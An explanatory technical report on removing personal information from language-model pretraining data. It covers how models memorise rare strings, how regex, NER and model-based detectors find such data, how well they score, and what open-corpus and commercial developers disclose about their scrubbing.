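# Removing Personal Information from Pretraining Data: Effects on What Language Models Know, Do and Leak

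## What scrubbing is and why models retain personal data

Scrubbing is the practice of finding personal information in text and deleting, masking or replacing it before a language model trains on that text. Personal information, also called personally identifiable information (PII), is text, such as a name, email address or phone number, that identifies a person on its own or combined with other facts. Developers scrub because most of their training text comes from the public web, which contains many such details. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) searched the Pile, an open collection of 383 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and estimated that it contains about 12.6 million email addresses, roughly one for every 30,000 tokens. Language models can reproduce parts of their training text, so an address left in that text may later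 appear in an answer to a stranger.

### How training stores a rare string

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. The model receives a stretch of text and computes, at every position, a probability for each possible next token. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these steps, as Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, set out:

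P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The training program scores each prediction by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. It then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss, and moves on to the next batch of text. The procedure does not distinguish between a regularity of English and a fact about one person.

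Training updates are larger when the model's prediction is more wrong. If a page contains the words "write to" followed by an email address, a model that already handles English might give "to" a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.1, and the first token of an unfamiliar address a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.9. The push on the correct token's output score equals one minus its probability, so it is 0.1 for "to" and 0.999 for the address token. Learning that specific address would reduce the second loss far more than getting better at English. Lukas and colleagues observe that the optimal solution to the training objective would be to memorise every record, which is both intractable and undesirable.

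A single push can fade, because many later updates move the same weights. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, measured this contest in Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints. Write g for the gradient of a passage's loss, averaged along the training step, and u for one component of the update that the program subtracts from the weights. That component then changes the passage's loss by

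−‖g‖ × ‖u‖ × cos(g, u)

An update in the same direction as g strengthens the model's memory of the passage, one in the opposite direction weakens it, and one at a right angle leaves it unchanged. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, memorised passages with more than five copies in the training data had a cosine of 0.3 to 0.4 with their own updates. The cosine was about 0.25 for memorised passages with five copies or fewer, and about 0.18 for passages the model had failed to memorise. Updates from the rest of the data steadily opposed the heavily copied passages, so those passages needed repetition to stay memorised. Updates from other data were almost at a right angle to the rarer memorised passages, so they did little to overwrite them. This could plausibly explain how a model retains an address that appeared on a single page. However, the evidence comes from 32 passages of each kind, mostly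 ordinary English prose, and the researchers simulated the updates from saved checkpoints.

Experiments that plant text in the training data give firmer evidence about cause. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a pretraining run that included canaries (invented secrets used to test whether a model leaks them) repeated 1, 4 or 16 times. Canaries made of rare tokens leaked most. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted invented biographies and other passages up to 256 times into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Models trained on the larger set memorized less from the same number of copies. Passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training were forgotten by the end, while those confined to the last quarter were easier to extract than those spread throughout. An 8-billion-parameter model also retained text after fewer repetitions than a 1-billion-parameter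 one. Large commercial training runs use many trillions of tokens, which makes a model less likely to retain a given address, but they also train much bigger models, which makes retention more likely. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how memorization works than of how much any current commercial model memorizes.

### One notice through the pipeline

Suppose a crawler, a program that collects web pages, fetches this invented notice:

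> Tarnbeck Chess Club has a new treasurer, Ilona Marwick. To pay your subscription, write to ilona.marwick@tarnbeckchess.example or ring 614-555-0142. Ilona, the only blind piano tuner in Tarnbeck, has played for the club since 2011.

Scrubbing starts with detection. A pattern matcher finds the email address and the phone number, and a name-finding model probably marks "Ilona Marwick" and the later "Ilona". Neither is likely to mark the words about the blind piano tuner as personal, although anyone in Tarnbeck would know who that is.

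A detector marks stretches of text and labels each with its type. Deciding what to do with the marked text is a separate step. The *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) leaves it to "the surrounding system" to mask, remove, replace or pseudonymise it. Two developers using the same detector can therefore train on quite different text.

| Action | What reaches the model |
|---|---|
| Delete the strings | Tarnbeck Chess Club has a new treasurer, . To pay your subscription, write to or ring . , the only blind piano tuner in Tarnbeck, has played for the club since 2011. |
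| Insert placeholders | Tarnbeck Chess Club has a new treasurer, PERSON1. To pay your subscription, write to EMAIL1 or ring PHONE1. PERSON2, the only blind piano tuner in Tarnbeck, has played for the club since 2011. |
| Pseudonymise | Tarnbeck Chess Club has a new treasurer, Petra Lindholm. To pay your subscription, write to petra.lindholm@clubmail.example or ring 614-555-0178. Petra, the only blind piano tuner in Tarnbeck, has played for the club since 2011. |
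| Drop the document | Nothing from this page; the club's other pages stay |
| Drop the website | Nothing from the club's site |

Deletion removes the strings and leaves ungrammatical sentences. The model can still learn that the club has a treasurer and that a blind piano tuner plays there, but it also gets some training in writing sentences with missing words.

A placeholder is a fixed tag that keeps the sentence whole. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses numbered tags to scrub prompts because they also let a model tell people apart. However, its scheme gives every distinct string its own number, so a first name on its own counts as a new person. In the table, Ilona therefore becomes PERSON2, and the notice seems to describe two people. Lukas and colleagues used the same mask for everything. They regard tags that give the type of information, and codes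 that stay the same for the same person, as weaker scrubbing because the remaining links let an attacker gather facts about one person across many sentences.

Models also learn the tags themselves. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned (trained further) on medical and legal text containing placeholders put placeholders into their answers more often, even when the user had supplied the real details. Tags are much rarer in web text. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open training set of three trillion tokens, reports placeholders in 0.02% of web documents. In test runs with small models, performance did not differ between removing a string and replacing it with a tag.

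Pseudonymisation replaces real details with realistic invented ones. In *Current State in Privacy-Preserving Text Preprocessing for Domain-Agnostic NLP*, Sinha, Saha and Saha (2025) give an example in which John, an engineer at Microsoft, becomes Mike, an engineer at Apple. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) prefer pseudonymisation to masking in CuratorKIT, their library for preparing training data, because the text still reads naturally. They argue that a bare tag corrupts a document's structure and worsens the questions and answers that other models generate from it. CuratorKIT uses the same false name throughout one sample and chooses a new one for the next, so nobody can link a person's samples by the pseudonym, and a model cannot accumulate knowledge about that person under any one name. The model does learn the false claim that Petra Lindholm keeps the accounts in Tarnbeck.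 If a real Petra Lindholm exists, the scrubbed notice has attached another woman's disability to her.

Dropping the document is the mildest action in the table that also removes the mention of the piano tuner. Dolma drops web pages with more than five detected strings and tags the strings in the rest. Its detectors look for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet), so they would find two in the notice, tag both, and leave Ilona's name in place. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Llama 3's developers removed whole web domains that held large amounts of personal information. A rule like that would remove the club's match reports and chess lessons along with the information about its treasurer. If a regional federation has reprinted the notice on its own site, that copy stays in the training set unless a filter removes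 it too.

### Patterns, name-finders and larger models

The detectors that take the least compute are regular expressions, or regexes, which are written patterns that match strings of a fixed form. An email regex, for example, matches permitted characters followed by an @ sign and a domain. Regexes work well only when few harmless strings share the form. Subramani and colleagues found that their phone number detector flagged 2147483647, the largest whole number that many programs can store, because it has ten digits and begins with a Dallas area code. They added rules that check area codes and look for nearby words suggesting a part number or an ISBN. Names have no fixed form, so a regex can find a name such as "Ilona Marwick" only if someone supplies it beforehand.

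Named-entity recognition (NER) fills that gap. Developers train a model on text in which people have labelled the names of persons, places and organisations, and the model then uses context to label new text. Many tools combine NER with pattern matching, including Presidio, a widely used open-source detector from Microsoft. Context can also mislead a model. The NER model that Yashwant and colleagues used labelled the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person until they added a list of exceptions. Training data limits these models too. *PRvL* (2025) reports that a redactor trained on English did poorly on Spanish. For *StarCoder* (2023), developers trained their own recogniser to find names, usernames, emails, keys, passwords and IP addresses in code, and it beat regexes on all three types that the regexes covered.

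The third family consists of larger language models and classifiers built from them. *Introducing OpenAI Privacy Filter* describes a language model that OpenAI converted into a labeller. It marks a whole text in one pass, using eight categories, and aims to distinguish information about private individuals from information that is properly public. Other developers give a general-purpose model instructions in plain language. *Olmo 3* (2025) used the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to read the first page of each PDF in its collection. The model looked for details that are sensitive on their own, such as government ID numbers, and for medical, employment or similar facts that the page tied to a specific individual. Under the second criterion, it could flag a PDF of the Tarnbeck notice because of the last sentence, which the simpler detectors missed.

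Developers do not use the best detector everywhere because of its computing cost. Yashwant and colleagues timed their detectors on one workstation, using invented CVs averaging 523 characters. Regexes took 0.20 milliseconds per CV, regexes plus NER 13.48, and Presidio 37.59. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a training set of 15 trillion tokens. At four characters per token, a common rule of thumb for English, that is about 115 billion texts of CV length. A single process would need about nine months for the regexes, 49 years for regexes plus NER, and 137 years for Presidio. A thousand processors would cut the 137 years to 50 days. Dolma's developers called model-based detection impractical at their scale, and Subramani and colleagues call it infeasibly slow. The estimates above suggest that the obstacle is budget, and a company able to train a frontier model could pay for the processing.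 The timings come from short documents, so the estimates give an order of magnitude at best.

Detecting personal information with large language models takes still more computing. Reading a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes roughly six. Passing a whole training set through a 12-billion-parameter detector therefore takes about as much computing as training a 4-billion-parameter model on it. Olmo 3's developers checked only the first pages of documents in a pool of 160 million PDFs. Privacy Filter is designed to use less computing. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for any one token, so by the same rule it needs about 1/240 as much computing per token as a 12-billion-parameter model.

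### Scoring a detector

Imagine a batch of pages with 100 personal strings in it. A detector marks 80 stretches of text, and 60 of those really are personal. Precision, the share of marks that are right, is 60/80, or 75%. Recall, the share of the personal strings found, is 60/100, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

Forty personal strings remain in the training data, and the pipeline damages twenty harmless ones. F1 doesn't show which error is more common, since a detector with 60% precision and 75% recall would also score 0.67. Missed strings matter more for privacy, while false alarms matter more for the quality of the training text. Many detectors have a threshold that can be adjusted to reduce one kind of error at the expense of increasing the other.

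Precision is much easier to measure than recall. Researchers can check a sample of the detector's marks, as Subramani and colleagues did with 1,750. To measure recall, someone has to read the raw text and find what the detector missed, and reading private data on that scale would itself be a privacy problem. Recall figures therefore come mostly from smaller labelled collections, often of invented text, and may not hold for the open web.

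### Repeating, linking and guessing

A model has memorised a specific training string if it has retained the string well enough to produce it, and extraction means getting the model to do so. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, which splits a 100-token training passage in half, gives the model the first 50 tokens and checks whether it continues with the other 50. For personal data, Subramani and colleagues gave the model up to 80 tokens of the text before an email address or phone number and counted a success only if it produced the string exactly. An exact match is hard to produce because the probabilities of the individual tokens multiply. If an address has eight tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole address has a probability of 0.43. If one of those tokens instead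 has a probability of 0.01, the figure falls to about 1 in 200.

A model can produce a string from its training data without having memorised it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) point out that a capable model will repeat any sentence pasted into its prompt, whether or not the sentence was in its training data. They call for running the same procedure on similar text that the model cannot have trained on, and inferring memorisation only where the training text scores higher than that baseline can explain. On ten-token endings from Wikipedia, which are about the length of many email addresses and phone numbers, a 32-billion-parameter model reproduced text it had never trained on about a quarter as often as text it had trained on.

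A model given the notice up to the words "write to" might complete Ilona Marwick's email address by repeating the string in its original context. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this verbatim memorisation, and distinguishes it from associative memorisation, in which the model might supply the address when simply asked for Ilona's email, because training had linked it to her name. Associative memorisation is more worrying because a stranger needs to know only her name to get the address.

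The address might also never have appeared in the training data. Many organisations build email addresses from a first name, a dot and a surname, so anyone who knows Ilona's name and the club's domain could guess hers. Luo and colleagues found that models inferred addresses this way both for people in the training data and for people outside it. A phone number is harder to guess, since the seven digits after the area code allow up to ten million combinations. But many of the apparent phone-number leaks they inspected followed a prompt that already contained most of the digits, for instance in a fax number. Scrubbing can stop a model from repeating the address in the notice, but the model can still guess it while the name and the domain remain in other text. Scrubbing also breaks the link between a person and a detail only if every page that makes the link is scrubbed.

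Models can infer more than contact details. Wei and colleagues trained models on invented chat logs and tested whether the models could match a username to a personality that the logs implied but didn't state. Some matching was possible but difficult.

### Facts that identify in combination

Direct identifiers, such as names, phone numbers and home addresses, can each identify a person on their own. Indirect identifiers, also called quasi-identifiers, such as gender, age, occupation or a description of someone's appearance, identify a person only in combination. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study from 2000 which found that postal code, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans; Lukas and colleagues give a range of 63 to 87%. Those figures apply to structured population records. Web pages rarely list those three facts together, but they often contain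 more unusual ones. For example, the phrase "the only blind piano tuner in Tarnbeck" identifies one person without giving a name.

Krčo and colleagues argue that ordinary recall is a poor guide to this risk because it gives every string the same weight. The notice contains five personal items: the full name, the first name, the email address, the phone number and the description. A detector that catches all but the description has a recall of 80%, but anybody who knows the town can identify Ilona as easily as before. Lukas and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no publicly available NER model tagged such descriptions. Larger language models can in principle recognise them, but most of the tools in RAT-Bench did little to reduce the risk from details that a text only implied.

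The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also treats text as anonymous, and therefore exempt, only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the individual directly or indirectly. Text that has only lost its direct identifiers is pseudonymous, and the regulation still applies. Under the British standard for health data, any combination of recorded facts should match at least five people, but the notice with placeholders matches only one.

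## What developers say they remove from training text

### Why developers scrub

The General Data Protection Regulation exempts anonymous models, just as it exempts anonymous text, so developers have a reason to want their models to qualify. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A developer can claim anonymity only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about anyone in the training set is insignificant, whether through an attack or an ordinary question. National regulators decide case by case, partly from the developer's documentation. The Board also said that replacing real names and email addresses with invented ones is one measure that can help a developer justify training on personal data.

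A developer's record of deleted email addresses is useful evidence of effort, but it does not show that the remaining risk is insignificant, because the test concerns what people can get out of the finished model.

Some developers give more practical reasons. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open Swiss models, cites the risk that a model will memorise personal information. FineWeb's developers scrubbed their corpus for its public release, according to *The FineWeb Datasets*. Anyone can download and search a published corpus, so scrubbing it protects people even if no model trains on it. This reason does not apply to companies that keep their training text secret.

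### What the open corpora remove

The BigScience research collaboration built the ROOTS corpus, 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages, to train its BLOOM model. According to *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023), the team used regexes to redact email addresses, social media handles, IP addresses and a broad class of identifiers that includes phone and credit card numbers. The paper describes this step only for text from OSCAR, a web-crawl collection that supplied 38% of the corpus. For the sources that contributors gathered themselves, it gives an "exhaustive" list of cleaning functions. None of these searches the text for personal information, though one drops Wikimedia user pages.

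The filters for later web corpora cover fewer types of personal information. Dolma's regexes leave out social media handles and card numbers, and FineWeb's developers anonymised only email addresses and public IP addresses. *FineWeb2* (2025) extends the FineWeb approach to more than 1,000 languages other than English. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a model whose training data included five of those languages, FineWeb2 anonymises the same two types, and names and phone numbers may still be present. FineWeb2's developers provide a removal request form, but it helps only people who suspect that their details are in the corpus. FineWeb's rules would mask Ilona Marwick's email address in the Tarnbeck notice but leave her name and phone number.

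Two European projects also remove or replace identifiers common in their regions. Apertus's developers replace IBANs, the international bank account numbers common in Europe. In Poland, Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2026) report in *Bielik 11B v3* that they removed phone numbers, email addresses, web addresses and PESEL numbers, which are 11-digit national identity numbers that encode the holder's date of birth and sex. Bielik's documents are 54% Polish and 21% English, with the rest in 30 other languages, but the report mentions no national identity number other than PESEL.

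| Corpus or model | What the developers target | Method | Action | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROOTS, web-crawl part | Emails, handles, IP addresses, phone, card and similar numbers | Regex | Redact | 13 |
| Dolma | Emails, phone numbers, IP addresses | Regex | Insert placeholders; drop pages with more than five | English |
| Olmo 3, PDFs only | Government IDs, login details, private facts tied to a person | Two language models and a set of rules | Drop the document | English |
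| FineWeb | Emails, public IP addresses | Regex | Anonymise | English |
| FineWeb2 | Emails, public IP addresses | Regex | Anonymise | Over 1,000, without English |
| Apertus | Emails, IP addresses, IBANs | Regex | Insert placeholders | 1,811 |
| Bielik v3 | PESEL numbers, phone numbers, emails, web addresses | Not specified | Remove | 32 |
| Llama 3 | Websites with large amounts of personal information | Website filter | Drop the website | Multilingual |

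The developers of these corpora don't list names among the strings they mask. Bielik's developers present their list as examples, so it may be incomplete. StarCoder's developers used a trained recogniser to find names, but only in computer code. Few projects that publish their methods appear to mask names in ordinary web text.

BigScience members wrote a library called muliwai that recognises names in more than 100 languages. The program tags the names in a sentence, translates the sentence into another language such as English, and checks whether the tags are still there. It then tags the translation separately, translates it back and matches the result to the original. This lets a recogniser for a well-resourced language help find names in a poorly resourced one. The team released the library but did not use it on the ROOTS corpus. They gave three reasons: the corpus was large, they had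 limited time to use their computing allocation, and they could not fully assess how the altered text would affect a language model.

Cheaper computing would solve only the first two problems. Dolma's developers saw no difference in test runs between removing strings and tagging them, but that result does not settle the third problem. *Dolma* attributes it to the tiny share of text affected, and names appear in a far larger share of web pages.

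Whether a name should be removed can depend on the document it appears in. *Olmo 3* gives the example of a conference paper that lists its authors and their employers. A bank statement might contain the same name and employer, but the developers considered it clearly unsuitable for training. They concluded that a filter must take account of a document's type, and based their rule on whether documents of that type are meant for the public. After the first-page check for sensitive information, a second, smaller language model classified each PDF from its first 5,000 characters, and a set of rules combined the two results. This removed 4.9% of the PDFs, leaving 148 million.

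This is the most discriminating filter in the table, but PDFs supplied only 14% of Olmo 3's main pretraining mix, while web pages supplied 76%. The main account of how the developers prepared those pages covers spam, adult content, language, duplicates, topic and quality, but includes no separate step for personal information. Llama 3's website filter is more practical for web text because it accepts or rejects whole sites. It can remove names without a name detector, but only from sites it rejects.

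Several of these choices affect more than one model. Apertus and Bielik both used text from FineWeb, so FineWeb's rules had shaped the data before either team applied its own. Bielik also started from the weights of Mistral 7B, a model from the French company Mistral, so Bielik's filter had no effect on any personal information that model had already learned.

The documents do not show how much scrubbing changes a finished model either. Apertus's developers combined scrubbing with two other measures that could reduce leakage. They removed all text from websites that had opted out of AI crawlers by January 2025, including text collected before the opt-out, which removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest. They also left 2% of tokens out of the training loss, so that the model would have gaps in passages it might otherwise recite. If Apertus leaked few email addresses, it would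 be hard to tell how much the regexes contributed. Separating the effects would require training otherwise identical models with and without scrubbing.

### How much personal information the corpora hold

The most systematic count comes from Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, who searched ten English-language corpora for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They ran one regex for each type over each corpus and discarded some likely mistakes, such as a supposed phone number near the word "ISBN". They then checked up to 100 matches of each type per corpus by hand and scaled the total accordingly:

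estimated true items = regex matches × share of checked matches that were right

In RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for the first Llama model, the regex found 74.7 million phone numbers. Of the 100 that the researchers checked, 94 were right, which gives an estimate of 70.3 million. The table shows their estimates in millions. The last column divides the email estimates by the researchers' token counts.

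| Corpus | Emails | Phone numbers | IP addresses | Emails per million tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| mC4-en (web) | 201.4 | 4,068.0 | 97.9 | 74 |
| OSCAR (web) | 62.8 | 107.2 | 3.2 | 132 |
| RedPajama (mixed) | 35.2 | 70.3 | 1.1 | 34 |
| The Pile (mixed) | 19.9 | 38.0 | 4.1 | 70 |
| C4 (web) | 7.6 | 19.7 | 0.8 | 50 |
| The Stack (code) | 4.3 | 45.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| LAION-2B-en (image captions) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 21 |
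| S2ORC (research papers) | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0 | 11 |
| peS2o (research papers) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 9 |
| OpenWebText (web) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 47 |

These rates differ from the published ones for C4, OSCAR and mC4-en because Elazar and colleagues appear to have mixed up the three corpora's token totals. They conclude that mC4-en has the most personal information per token. With the totals matched correctly, OSCAR has the most email addresses per token, but mC4-en still has the most phone numbers, with about 1,500 per million tokens compared with OSCAR's 225.

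Some of these estimates are much more certain than others. The figure of 1.5 million for S2ORC rests on the one phone number the researchers found to check in their sample. In The Stack, 9 of the 100 phone numbers checked were genuine, so sampling error alone would allow a true total between about 24 and 82 million. For the Pile, Elazar and colleagues estimate 19.9 million email addresses, while Subramani, Ghate and Diab give 12.6 million in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*. Sampling error in the hand-checked matches cannot readily explain a gap that large, so the choice of regex and the standard for a correct match probably matter too.

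The estimates correct for false alarms but not for missed items, which the researchers found hard to measure. Their phone regex matches only ten digits grouped in the North American way, so it would miss many numbers from elsewhere. But the totals count every appearance of a string, and about half of RedPajama's documents are exact duplicates of others. Many of the addresses and phone numbers also belong to organisations. The table therefore measures how much matching text a model would be trained on, and the number of people exposed could be much smaller.

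The researchers also did not count names, but their work on duplicated and templated text gives an idea of what such a count would include. In RedPajama they found placeholder pages for secondary school alumni, each with one person's name. The regexes in most open pipelines would leave these pages unchanged. C4 contains near-identical pages from a reverse phone lookup site, each for a different phone number. A phone regex might catch those numbers one by one, while a website filter could remove them all at once.

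The email rates also suggest that even a small error rate could leave millions of addresses in a modern corpus. FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens come from Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages also used for C4 and OSCAR. If the unscrubbed text had between 50 and 132 email addresses per million tokens, it contained roughly 0.75 to 2 billion addresses. A detector that caught 99% of them would miss between 7.5 and 20 million. This estimate is rough because the projects count tokens differently and select different pages. Apertus's developers describe their scrubbing as "best-effort" but give no error rate alongside that description, and the account of Bielik's filter gives none either. Without an error rate, readers cannot tell whether a pipeline leaves thousands or millions of addresses in the text.

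### What frontier developers disclose

The largest commercial developers use some of the same raw material. OpenAI and Anthropic both name Common Crawl as a source in documents they published in 2026 under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*). *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) notes that this requirement is partly meant to help people exercise their data protection rights.

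The public summaries give people little useful information. When enforcement began in August 2026, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had found 39 of them and believed another 20 were missing. They mostly gave the summaries a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5, a model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. It mentions filtering for illegal content but not for personal information. In the optional field for other details about data processing, the company wrote "Not applicable". Anthropic's system card *Claude Fable 5* lists deduplication and classification among the company's cleaning methods without specifying what the classifiers detect. Anthropic may well filter personal information,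 but these documents do not establish whether it does. Google's *Generative AI and Privacy policy recommendations* is slightly more specific, stating that cleaning data and deleting duplicates makes the company's models less likely to output personal data. Deduplication should help with strings that many pages repeat, but it leaves one copy of each.

OpenAI discloses more, though little of it in the required summary. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has one sentence on the subject, which mentions "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information" without describing the types covered or the method. The sentence appears under public datasets and user data, but not under the pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected, although the same filters may apply there. OpenAI used nearly identical wording in its system card for GPT-5.6. The company also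 acknowledges that filtering is incomplete, stating in its *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* that some of its data may include personal information.

OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) gives a fuller account. The company first excludes known sources of personal data, such as websites that compile it. It then removes duplicates, partly to make the model less likely to learn about private individuals. After that, Privacy Filter masks the remaining personal information, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. OpenAI differs in this from the developers of the open corpora, who leave names in place.

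However, OpenAI does not aim to remove every name. The detector is supposed to distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private person's contact details. OpenAI explains in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that models may learn from personal information to recognise public figures and to understand how names and addresses work in language. If the filter works as intended, a GPT model could learn about a head of state from a web page on which the filter masks a constituent's name. OpenAI does not explain in these documents whether it treats people such as local councillors or published researchers as public figures.

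In 2026 OpenAI released a public version of Privacy Filter, whose categories include private people, addresses and dates. Outsiders can test this version, but OpenAI uses a separately fine-tuned one for its own work, and its announcement has accuracy figures only for the public version. Even exact figures for the internal version would not be enough to estimate how many names remain in the training text, because that also depends on how many names the text contained and which ones OpenAI chose to keep.

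## How accurately detectors find personal data

### Checking regexes on the Pile

The estimate that the Pile contains 12.6 million email addresses came from an audit of how often regexes match the wrong text. Subramani and colleagues ran their own detectors and an older set by Elazar and colleagues over the whole corpus. They sampled 250 matches from each detector, 1,750 in all, and checked them by hand. They then multiplied each of their own detectors' totals by its share of genuine matches, as Elazar and colleagues had done. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

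| Type | Matches | Expected true items | Precision | Wrong matches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Email addresses | 16.39 million | 12.62 million | 77% | 3.77 million |
| IP addresses | 7.80 million | 4.41 million | 57% | 3.39 million |
| US and Canadian phone numbers | 1.28 million | 278,000 | 22% | 998,000 |
| The same with the +1 country code | 172,000 | 29,000 | 17% | 143,000 |

A pipeline that masked every match would wrongly mask about 8.3 million strings, nearly a third of everything it masked. That is one error in about 46,000 tokens, so most pages would have none. But for each genuine phone number without a country code, it would also mask between three and four harmless numbers. Most of the errors would probably be in text full of long numbers, such as code, data tables and parts lists.

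Adding rules doesn't prevent every false match. The detector mistook the constant 2147483647 for a Dallas phone number. Written as 214-748-3647, it passes the checks that the researchers added, because the area code and the next three digits are both valid. Masking would turn a line of code that sets MAXINT to 2147483647 into one that sets it to PHONE1. Many programs use this constant, so the pipeline would remove it repeatedly, and a model might never learn its value.

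Measured precision also depends on who checks the matches. Elazar and colleagues estimated that the Pile contains 38 million phone numbers, more than a hundred times as many as the newer audit found. When Subramani and colleagues checked the older phone regex on the same corpus, they judged almost none of its matches genuine. As with the two email estimates, the two groups probably used different regexes and different standards for a correct match.

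The newer audit measured only precision, so recall is still unknown. If the email regex finds 90% of the addresses in the Pile, about 1.4 million remain after masking, compared with 12.6 million if it finds half.

### How Privacy Filter labels a text

According to the *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, OpenAI built Privacy Filter by first training a small language model to predict the next token. It then replaced the layer that predicted the next token with one that assigns a label. It also let the model use the text on both sides of each token, whereas a model that generates text can use only the preceding text.

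To label a document, the model splits it into tokens and passes them through eight layers. In each layer, it can use the 128 tokens on either side of a token to process that token. It then gives every token 33 scores. One score is for "background", meaning text that is not personal. The other 32 cover eight categories with four labels each. The categories are private people, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. The four labels mark a token as the beginning, inside or end of a stretch of personal data, or as the whole stretch.

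Picking the best label for each token separately could produce impossible results, such as a name with an end but no beginning. A decoder therefore compares whole sequences of labels and keeps the permitted one with the highest total:

score of a sequence = sum of its token scores + sum of its transition scores

The transition scores rate each step from one label to the next, including the start and end of the text. If "Ilona" and "Marwick" are one token each, the model might give "Ilona" a probability of 0.55 for background and 0.45 for the beginning of a private person's name, and "Marwick" 0.10 for background and 0.90 for the end of such a name. Choosing the most probable label for each token separately would give background followed by end, a sequence the decoder forbids. Without the transition scores, beginning followed by end has a probability of 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.405, against 0.055 for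 two background labels, so the decoder marks the full name. Users can adjust six settings to make the decoder more likely to start or continue a marked stretch, which raises recall and usually lowers precision.

The label definitions exclude public people, so the model has no separate step for this. A name counts only if it belongs to a private person, and a phone number only if it is associated with one. OpenAI trained the model on public and synthetic examples, using GPT-5 models to supply some of the missing labels. The model learned from these examples which contexts suggest a private person.

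The filter would probably mark Ilona Marwick's name in the Tarnbeck notice. It is less certain to mark the phone number, which might belong to the club. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, observe that the filter does not flag organisations' numbers under its definition. The filter also masks some details that don't seem to fit its definitions. In a sample business email that OpenAI uses to demonstrate the filter, it masks the date of a product launch as a private date and a project file number as an account number.

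### OpenAI's scores and outside tests

The *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* reports, as its main result, precision of 0.940, recall of 0.980 and an F1 of 0.960 on PII-Masking-300k, a multilingual collection of invented texts. These are token-level scores, so a detector that marks half a name gets partial credit. F1 was 0.926 when marks had to begin and end exactly where the personal data did.

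OpenAI then raised the token F1 to 0.974 by correcting the benchmark. It used GPT-5.4 to review stretches of text that the filter had marked but the benchmark had not, and the model classified about 10,000 of them as personal information missing from the benchmark's labels. Human reviewers agreed in all 100 cases they checked. OpenAI also tried this with stretches that the benchmark had labeled but the filter had not marked. Reviewers agreed with the model only 85% of the time, so OpenAI left those labels unchanged. The correction mainly removes false alarms, and it cannot reveal personal details that both the benchmark and the filter missed.

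A stress test on simple English sentences is more informative about web text. Overall recall was 0.86 when a sentence stated the type of detail first, as in "This is my home landline number", 0.71 when the explanation came afterwards, and 0.58 when there was none. For phone numbers, recall fell from 0.92 to 0.57 and then to 0.32. Recall for names fell much less, from 0.99 to 0.96 and then to 0.89, while recall for addresses never exceeded 0.41. Web pages often print a phone number in a footer or a list without saying whose it is, so a pretraining pipeline's recall may be closer to the middle and lower figures.

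The filter is better than regexes at finding disguised addresses. People sometimes write "dot" instead of "." to hide an email address from automated collectors, and this also defeats a simple regex. On 85 disguised email and web addresses, the filter had a recall of 0.98 but a precision of only 0.56.

In an independent test published in August 2026, Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the released model without further training on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages and counted a detection as correct only if its boundaries matched exactly. The English results include three other systems: Presidio; GLiNER, a compact model that looks for whatever types of data the user names in plain words; and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024.

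| English benchmark | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GLiNER | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI4Privacy, general text | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Nemotron, general text | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Kiji, customer support | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Gretel, finance | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
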